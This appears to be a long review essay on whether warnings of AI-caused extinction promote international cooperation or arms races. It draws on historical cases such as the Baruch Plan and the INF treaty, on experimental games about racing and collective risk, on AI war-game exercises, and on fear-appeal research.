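Sears traced how this happened through three detailed case studies: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the biological weapons convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. He finished just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his AI case cannot show whether the extinction warnings of 2023 and later have worked.

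The ten cases also provide fewer than ten independent tests, because four concern nuclear weapons, two concern the climate, and the same few governments decided nearly all of them. Rival great powers can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on non-proliferation, biological weapons and ozone.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov assess the same history differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), judging that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They also give another reason for the failures. Policymakers working in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as permanent features of the world, and people seldom take emergency measures against something they regard as permanent. If that is right, policymakers could fail to act even when they don't fear a rival.

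### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began campaigning to bring it under international control. They formed a federation, lobbied Congress and set out to alarm people. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was writing to frighten them, and that he was frightened himself. A book of the scientists' essays, *One World or None*, came out that March.

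In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs, enough to destroy several cities but far too few for what Deudney (2024) calls "species suicide". The scientists were asking governments to act on a forecast of what the weapons would become, as people who warn about superintelligence do now.

Governments briefly took radical ideas for controlling nuclear weapons seriously. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years from 1944 to 1951 and draw lessons for newer technologies. In passages reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they identify two conditions that made such ideas acceptable: the new technology was spectacularly disruptive, and international politics already seemed to be in crisis. On this account, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the end of the Second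 World War added to the effect of the scientists' rhetoric.

A committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer made the most ambitious proposal in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the State Department published on 28 March 1946. The committee argued that inspectors alone could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* explains that the committee wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to take over the world's uranium and thorium, starting at the mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory says that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on quick punishment, so it could work only if Moscow took part willingly.

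President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added swift penalties for violators, which no country could veto. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its veto on the matter while the United States still had its bombs. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying existing bombs first. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

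Baruch's speech in June 1946 was as apocalyptic as any about AI, and it did not produce cooperation. But the rhetoric probably wasn't why the plan failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme ten months earlier, and spies had already supplied American designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, gathers other explanations, including the growing Cold War, secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe write that support for radical control can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical". A government can safely endorse such a plan if it expects the other side to reject it.

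The scientists' campaign may have had a worse effect at home. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that it helped prepare Americans to support nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. The scientists had told frightened people that international control would keep them safe. When efforts to establish it failed, people were still afraid, and the protection still available was a larger American arsenal. An extinction warning could plausibly turn into support for an arms race in this way, but this is hard to test because Soviet conduct in Europe and the Korean War would have frightened Americans anyway.

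### Who speaks for humanity

Hatz writes that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. The plan was presented as serving all of humanity, but its terms favoured the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, make a more general objection of this kind to Sears's earlier work, which recommended that governments put the survival of humanity at the centre of security policy. They fear that a powerful group could present its own interests as those of the species. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity and how to save it, and making that decision is a form of power. They point out that "humanity" has not always included everyone, since people who used the word in the past classed some other humans as savages.

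They also doubt that the logic of security can be scaled up from a state to the planet. It developed inside states, with a sovereign who could declare an emergency and an enemy outside the borders. Applied to the whole world, it could bring with it the idea of a world government that nobody chose. Emergency measures might also have no obvious end, because a threat such as an invading army eventually goes away, whereas a risk is only the possibility of harm, which always exists to some degree. They argue that this logic can lead to worldwide surveillance and policing, and cite as an example Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could let small groups destroy civilisation.

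Hobson and Corry describe a danger without trying to measure how often it occurs. The Baruch Plan suggests that the problem is practical as well as moral, because a rival who suspects a power grab won't sign an agreement. In AI policy, a scheme that let today's leading companies and countries keep their lead while stopping everyone else would arouse the most suspicion. A ban would constrain the leaders first, though other countries might still wonder who would run the inspections.

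### Nuclear fear before the 1987 treaty

Forty years after the Baruch Plan, public alarm did come before an agreement. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet ones, unless talks made them unnecessary. Large protests followed, including one of about a million people in New York in June 1982. In the autumn of 1983 Carl Sagan and other scientists published their warning about nuclear winter, and about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. President Reagan had seen it in advance and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". That November, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons might be cover for a real attack.

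In January 1984 Reagan softened his tone in a speech about the common interests of Americans and Russians. In 1985 he and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. A reactor at the Chernobyl power station exploded in April 1986. According to Dalby, industrial disasters like Chernobyl added to the argument from nuclear winter, which "made nonsense of claims" that major industrial states could sensibly fight one another. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each country's inspectors watching the other.

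The timing makes it less likely that fear alone produced the treaty. Fear peaked in late 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks as the American missiles arrived. Two other explanations fit the dates better. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and wanted relief from military spending. The American missiles also gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain, since some of them could reach its territory within minutes.

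Neither explanation accounts for Reagan's change of tone, which came more than a year before Gorbachev took office. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), attributes it partly to Reagan's growing fear of an accidental war. The coming election could also have encouraged him to sound peaceful. Most likely, fear made Reagan want an agreement and made voters ready to reward one, while Gorbachev's concessions made it possible. In the eventual agreement, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

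The two governments were also in a more equal position than in 1946. Each could destroy the other both before and after the treaty, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues give a similar explanation for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. They consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

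This complicates Sears's conclusion, because he presents saving the nation and saving humanity as competing stories, but in 1987 both supported the same course of action. Lewis-Jones, who shares Sears's aim, argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (2025) that protecting humanity can succeed only if states see it as part of their own national interest. On that view, a warning about AI does more good if it convinces an American or Chinese official that superintelligence would threaten their own state, whoever builds it.

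Ozone depletion was an easier case. *Ecological Security* describes it as a threat to people rather than to states. A few companies made most of the gases responsible, and substitutes were feasible. Most importantly, no country could defeat another by destroying the ozone layer first. In the race models' terms, the winner's advantage was close to zero, so fear of defeat did not compete with alarm about skin cancer. Success under those conditions is little evidence that countries will cooperate on AI, which many officials believe could decide the balance of power.

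### A reading of *Situational Awareness*

In 2024 Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, used Sears's two stories to analyse Aschenbrenner's essays. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, and three described a race with China. Two of the three principles of Aschenbrenner's "AGI Realism" concern American security and leadership, and the third is a general warning not to get things wrong. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner was telling the national story that had defeated efforts to protect everyone in Sears's cases.

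Futerman mainly argues that Aschenbrenner's essays help create the situation he claims to be describing. Aschenbrenner presents a government AGI project as the obvious conclusion for anyone who understands the technology. But such a project would need vast sums of money, which it would get only if people like him persuaded the government that national survival was at stake. Without that persuasion, Futerman argues, AGI might take longer to arrive and a pause would mean giving up less.

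He also doubts that the United States could use a lead as Aschenbrenner hopes, by slowing down for safety work at the critical moment. Officials who had spent years treating supremacy as a condition of survival would have to stop thinking that way just as they were about to win. He cites the Manhattan Project as a warning, because it began out of fear of a German bomb but continued after the German effort had failed. Military and political officials pushed aside the scientists who later wanted restraint.

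Critics have replied that Aschenbrenner's framing follows from his beliefs that researchers can solve the control problem given a lead of a year or two, and that a Chinese victory would be a disaster. Anyone who held both beliefs would write about China at length, so the way to answer him is to show that one of them is false. Aschenbrenner also says he wants to protect the free world and, through it, everyone. Futerman accepts that this motive may be sincere but expects the resulting policies to look just like nationalism, as similar policies often did in the Cold War.

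Other critics argue that if Washington won't act to save humanity, national-security officials may be the only people with enough influence to do so. Futerman answers that governments can still regulate AI through ordinary politics, using technical standards, safety tests and legal duties, and that declaring a national emergency would put these measures at risk. He also thinks a moratorium on AGI would be easier to win than action on climate change, because it would affect far fewer people and AI companies have publicly admitted the danger.

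The word counts are the weakest part of Futerman's case. An author who wants to persuade security officials will use their vocabulary, and Futerman didn't count the same words in other essays about AI. Security language also doesn't always lead to a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a national security lens is the most effective way to handle AI's dangers. Part of its plan is for states to deter any rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. This is a form of restraint, although the threats could themselves start a war.

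### Race talk without a race

Futerman's charge is part of an older argument about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race and an actual race as separate sources of danger. They warned that, between them, the two could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They asked AI researchers to respond and looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration.

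The story of an AI race can do harm even if no rival is racing. A regulator who accepts that any delay helps the enemy may drop a safety rule. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, predicts that race thinking will reduce precaution and dialogue whether the race is real or "a mere narrative". In *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that the real danger was that countries would rush unsafe systems into use because they believed they were in a race, not that they would fall behind.

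Talk of an AI race can also create one. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true, such as a rumour of insolvency that causes a run on a sound bank. With AI, an American adviser might say that China is racing for a decisive lead, prompting Congress to provide money and the government to restrict exports. Chinese officials, who can't tell whether the motive is caution or a bid for dominance, might then plan for the worse possibility and speed up their own work. The adviser could cite that work as proof. International relations scholars call the middle part of this sequence a security dilemma, because steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another.

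The "missile gap" is the best historical example of people believing in an arms race before it existed. Belfield and Ruhl describe it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). In the late 1950s leading American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. American leaders still went on to build about a thousand new missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up a comparable force. The false belief helped to start the build-up, but its continuation after officials knew the truth had more to do with the armed services, domestic politics and the wish to stay ahead.

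For AI, the evidence supports only part of the sequence. In a follow-up quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He finds that its promoters are almost exclusively in the West and often profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they feared that American conduct could provoke it to do so.

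These findings suggest that race talk went further than the facts supported, as the argument says. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already worried about such talk in 2017, and nine years later the argument's central prediction, a Chinese dash for superintelligence, had not clearly come true. Either the mechanism is slow or Chinese leaders pay less attention to American rhetoric than the argument assumes. The talk seems to have affected the United States more than China, and its influence on American policy is easier to trace.

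Rivalry between states can also cause the rhetoric. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious plans for global leadership in AI. When two states become rivals, talk of races and government spending both increase, and the talk need not have caused the spending. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, notes that talk of an AI arms race grew over the preceding five years even though critics had called it needlessly polarising.

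### How far the comparisons reach

Sears counts something as a case only if it includes a warning, so his comparison can suggest which kinds of rhetoric go with success, but it can't show whether warning people works better than staying quiet. His attention to failure was still a useful correction to earlier studies of securitisation, which mostly looked at attempts that succeeded.

Part of his result also follows from his definitions. If an attempt counts as a failure whenever states do too little, then failed attempts leave humanity in danger by definition. Futerman had made a similar claim. When a reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, Futerman admitted that he had worded it badly and added that states might sometimes act effectively even though macrosecuritisation had failed. The claim that national-security talk causes the failure can be tested, but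 to do so fairly, researchers would have to classify leaders' speeches without knowing how each case turned out. A historian who knows that the Baruch Plan collapsed will easily find national fears in the speeches of 1946, but could also have found many in those of 1987.

The verdicts also depend on how long a period the historian considers. International control of atomic energy had failed by 1949. Yet *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) points out that states eventually agreed on nuclear test bans and non-proliferation, beginning with a partial test ban in 1963. Such slow progress offers only modest reassurance to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. The world also came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, before the first of these agreements.

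AI differs from earlier threats in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Hatz's review lists common objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about the risks, and its future course is fast and uncertain. Zaidi and Dafoe add that people had seen what atomic bombs did to cities, while governments may have to make decisions about a later technology without such a demonstration. Ozone campaigners had satellite images of the hole and could offer manufacturers other chemicals. Campaigners against superintelligence can offer narrower AI systems as a substitute, but a government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely to consider them equivalent.

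Agreement on superintelligence could be easier to reach than agreement on the atomic bomb was in 1946. The United States already had the bomb then and the Soviet Union did not, so any deal had to begin with an unequal sacrifice. Nobody has superintelligence yet, and no government can be sure of getting it first. Each would be giving up only the chance of having it, which may be easier than giving up a weapon it already has, though this advantage shrinks if one side comes to believe that it is about to win.

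The choice of comparison also affects how people respond to warnings about AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that being first to build the atomic bomb clearly mattered during the Second World War, but that coming second or third made a less obvious difference in the Cold War. People who compare AI in 2026 to the bomb in 1943 will tend to see a warning as a reason to hurry, while those who compare it to the nuclear arsenals of 1983 have more reason to see a case for talks. Hatz defends the nuclear comparison for more modest purposes, such as ruling out policies that would not suit AI and making ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and a failed plan can be as useful for these purposes as a successful one.

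## Laboratory games: how people behave under shared danger and competition

Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same choice and change one thing at a time, whereas historians have only a handful of past warnings to compare, all from different circumstances. But the experiments are less realistic, because the players are mostly students or online workers who lose only a few pounds or euros in a simulated catastrophe.

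### A race between two companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people from the online platform Prolific. Each player represented a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more straight away. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

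Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, the rules imply these expected earnings in units:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | One Unsafe move against always Safe |
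|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is hardly a dilemma. At 60% or 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones, but a player can still beat a rival who always plays Safe by making a single Unsafe move, which adds little risk.

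Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to be linked to Unsafe play. Both predictions failed. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk.

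In the 10% version, which was added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because these players came from a later wave of recruitment and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

The better-known results come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted. Players tended to copy a rival's Unsafe move. If a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe (a coefficient of about 0.6). In the two researchers' preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reran the exploratory analysis on the public data and got almost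 identical coefficients. That confirms the calculation but adds no new participants, and Han co-wrote both papers.

Players also took more risks when they were behind, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies when both players had just chosen Safe, and it is significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first move. The rules could also explain it, because a player with no hope of catching up can't suffer a setback and so earns more by playing Unsafe, at no risk. A country or company that fell behind in a real AI race would not be protected from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

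The closest this experiment comes to an extinction warning is a higher maximum risk, and raising it from 60% to 90% made no difference. But players were given the risk as a fact, whereas governments hear it as a disputed claim, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every version included the phrase "technological supremacy", so the experiment can't show whether such language made players more reckless.

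The prize did not vary either. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests, in which people often took bigger risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. This supports the concern that belief in a decisive win encourages recklessness, although those experimenters changed the real rewards, not what people heard about them.

### Sharing the danger with a group

Climate researchers have studied the opposite situation, with no rival to beat and the same loss for everyone. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the standard version, the collective-risk game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six people get €40 each and have ten rounds to pay a total of €120 into a common fund, with each player giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps what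 they haven't given. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each level of risk. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

If everyone gives a fair share of the target, €20, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore right to keep their money, and those facing 50% had nothing to gain on average by paying. Surprisingly, half the groups facing a 90% risk still failed to reach the target, even though cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing.

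Whether prevention is worthwhile depends on its cost and the size of the loss as well as the probability, so this game doesn't show that people would ignore every catastrophe with a probability of 10%. Players could lose no more than what was left of their €40, while an extinction warning describes a loss that no experimenter can reproduce. The results do suggest that a danger has to be clearly worth preventing before a group will act, and that many groups will fail to prevent it even then.

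The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports a later game by Milinski's team in which people cooperated less if the reward for success came weeks later, and less still if it went to future generations. Warnings that AI could kill people alive today within a few years avoid this delay problem if listeners believe the timeline.

Communication can help people act against a shared danger. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 or 11 people played a similar game. Some of them could tell one another how they felt and what they expected to happen, and this was enough to reverse inaction. The Center for AI Safety hoped its 2023 statement would work in a similar way.

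### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) withheld this amount from some of their players. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost a sum of money.

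In the simplest version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In other versions the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, or both. Players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, before buying their chips.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average chips bought |
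|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| Chips needed | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold that would trigger the catastrophe, but not when they were uncertain about how bad it would be. Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but bought about half as many chips. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, whereas at least three-quarters gave less than their pledge when it was unknown.

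The incentives explain this. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. The last player can spend €6 on 15 chips and save €15, so that player gains by keeping the promise. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by just one percentage point. The buyer gains about €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip earns, but pays €1. Because the same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, uncertainty about the threshold turns a game of trust back into a prisoner's dilemma.

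A little uncertainty does not cause this damage. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theory's prediction that cooperation collapses once uncertainty about the threshold passes a certain level, and the players behaved as predicted. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, that level is reached when the possible thresholds span about 16 chips. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore make no difference, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 could rescue an agreement.

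Warning people of a catastrophe at an unknown threshold may still be better than not warning them. In another experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg compared "dangerous" climate change, which has a threshold, with "gradual" change, which has none. Players gave more when there was a threshold, even an uncertain one, though often too little to avoid crossing it.

Warnings about AI resemble the versions of the threshold game in which cooperation failed. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what level of capability would cause one. The 2023 pause letter set its limit at GPT-4 but didn't claim that slightly more powerful systems would cause disaster, and developers have since gone well past that limit. Cooperation in threshold games suffers most when players don't know the odds, and a government listening to AI experts is in a similar position. These results suggest that campaigners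 would gain more from agreement on where the danger starts than from making it sound worse.

The comparison is flawed, however, because chips add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint by all the others wouldn't remove the danger, and each developer would need to trust every other.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend relying less on fear and changing the incentives. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries benefited from joining as long as others joined too. A similar rule for AI, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to countries outside an agreement, wouldn't require anyone to know where the threshold for catastrophe is.

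People who warn of extinction describe a race to superintelligence that would combine a rival to beat with a danger to everyone. Players in the race game face only the rival, and players in the climate games face only the shared danger. The combination could be worse than either alone, because a company would gain the whole benefit of its own speed but bear only part of the added risk (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

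### Role-playing the race

Laboratory games leave out most of what governments and companies can do, such as spying, bargaining or going to war. Role-playing exercises include these options. The best documented is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and technology companies, for example the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

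*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the observations of three facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman's argument about preventive war predicts. In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one didn't. Military build-ups seemed less destabilising than cyber build-ups, perhaps because teams could hide their cyber power.

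Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many were working or training in the field. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Familiarity with extinction warnings evidently didn't stop players from racing once they were on a team.

But the exercise can't test whether real governments would do the same. The designers built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, and they gave each team its own conditions for victory. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and reported what they had seen. They had written records of only 17 games. No group played a version without the warnings or without the race, so nobody can tell which features caused the behaviour. AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses were among the groups that booked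 games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no government departments.

The research organisation RAND has involved more officials in its "Day After AGI" exercises, two-hour simulations of a crisis. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which players formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten more runs, in which 119 participants, including senior officials, faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. These players advise the American government, so the exercises can show what officials would consider in an emergency, but not how a real rival would respond.

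Such exercises also serve as warnings. *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lists among the game's aims making very advanced AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams. In 2025 the Canadian think tank CIGI hosted a day of scenarios with Canada's Privy Council Office. It then published *AI National Security Scenarios*, which urged governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately. To learn whether playing makes officials more cautious or more competitive, researchers would have to compare players with similar people who hadn't played.

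### Changing the words

To isolate the effect of rhetoric, an experimenter has to keep the game the same and change only its description. In the classic example, which was not about AI, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical, but about two-thirds cooperated in the "Community Game" and about one-third in the "Wall Street Game".

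Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a similar effect with a "Stock Market Game", but it disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's move. This suggests that the name changed what players expected of each other rather than how much they wanted to cooperate. If race talk works the same way, it could damage trust between two governments without making either keener to win. In an assurance game, that loss of trust can be enough to start a race.

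Pham and colleagues varied the wording of the AI race game, but their players were language models. When the instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may have been following an instruction to act a part. In closer testing, one model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time, so its choices are poor evidence of how a person who understood the game would respond to talk of an AI race.

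The pilot study *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* was posted on the forum LessWrong. Its 42 participants, recruited from a LessWrong channel on Telegram, estimated how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps. About half first had to imagine being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. This crisis story may have made people expect more cooperation, the opposite of what critics of race talk would predict. But the sample is tiny, and the participants were forecasting what two governments would do, with nothing of their own at stake.

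## Message experiments: what warnings of catastrophe do to the people who hear them

People usually hear of a danger from someone who wants them to take it seriously, and they may disbelieve the warning, worry about it, pass it on or act on it. Psychologists have studied the effects of frightening messages, mostly about health, since the 1950s. Experiments on warnings about AI are recent, and most record only what people think right after they read or hear the warning.

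### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when such messages work. Researchers still apply it widely, for example in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking.

In Witte's model, listeners first judge the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether they can do anything about it. People who think they can do something useful try to control the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. People who are frightened but see nothing useful to do try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated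 or turning against whoever gave it.

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described defensive reactions to frightening messages in 1953, after giving American high-school students lectures on tooth decay. The most frightening lecture changed the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that one of the reactions was aggression towards the speaker, which usually meant rejecting the speaker's arguments. An extinction warning could therefore provoke hostility towards the people who issue it, even if it names no enemy.

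Later evidence is more favourable to fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 of a standard deviation, which puts a typical listener ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message described an effective response or asked for a one-time action, but was still positive without either. The paper found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Single studies sometimes find a backfire effect. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, for example, cites an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

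Other psychologists think this average hides the main problem. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour by 0.31 of a standard deviation when efficacy was high and had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. The two results differ partly because Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Studies of behaviour are also scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

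Witte's theory implies that extinction warnings are at a disadvantage with the public, however credible they are. A smoker who is afraid of cancer can stop smoking, but someone who is afraid of superintelligence can only sign a petition, write to a politician or join a campaign, which won't work unless many other people do the same and a government responds. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a threat but no remedy. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* fits the theory better, because it proposes a prohibition and asks the reader only to sign.

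Frightened people may also respond in different ways. In a passage quoted in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore point out that a frightened person might sell shares, check the weather forecast or run. Similarly, someone frightened by AI might support a ban on superintelligence, or a national programme to build it before anyone else does. Researchers who measure only fear can't tell which of these policies a person would support.

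### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than smoking is, because no individual can prevent it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming. The comparison group read a passage of literature.

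Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1%. But people who had read it did less on a task that took effort. Participants could search pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight. Those who had read the gloomy message finished fewer pages than those who had read the literary passage.

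The tree result has two weaknesses. First, the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, they found that some of the negative effects remained and that five other messages increased planting. Second, about half of all participants finished all eight pages, which left little room for any message to do better. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may make planting a few trees seem pointless, as Witte's theory would predict, but they didn't test this explanation.

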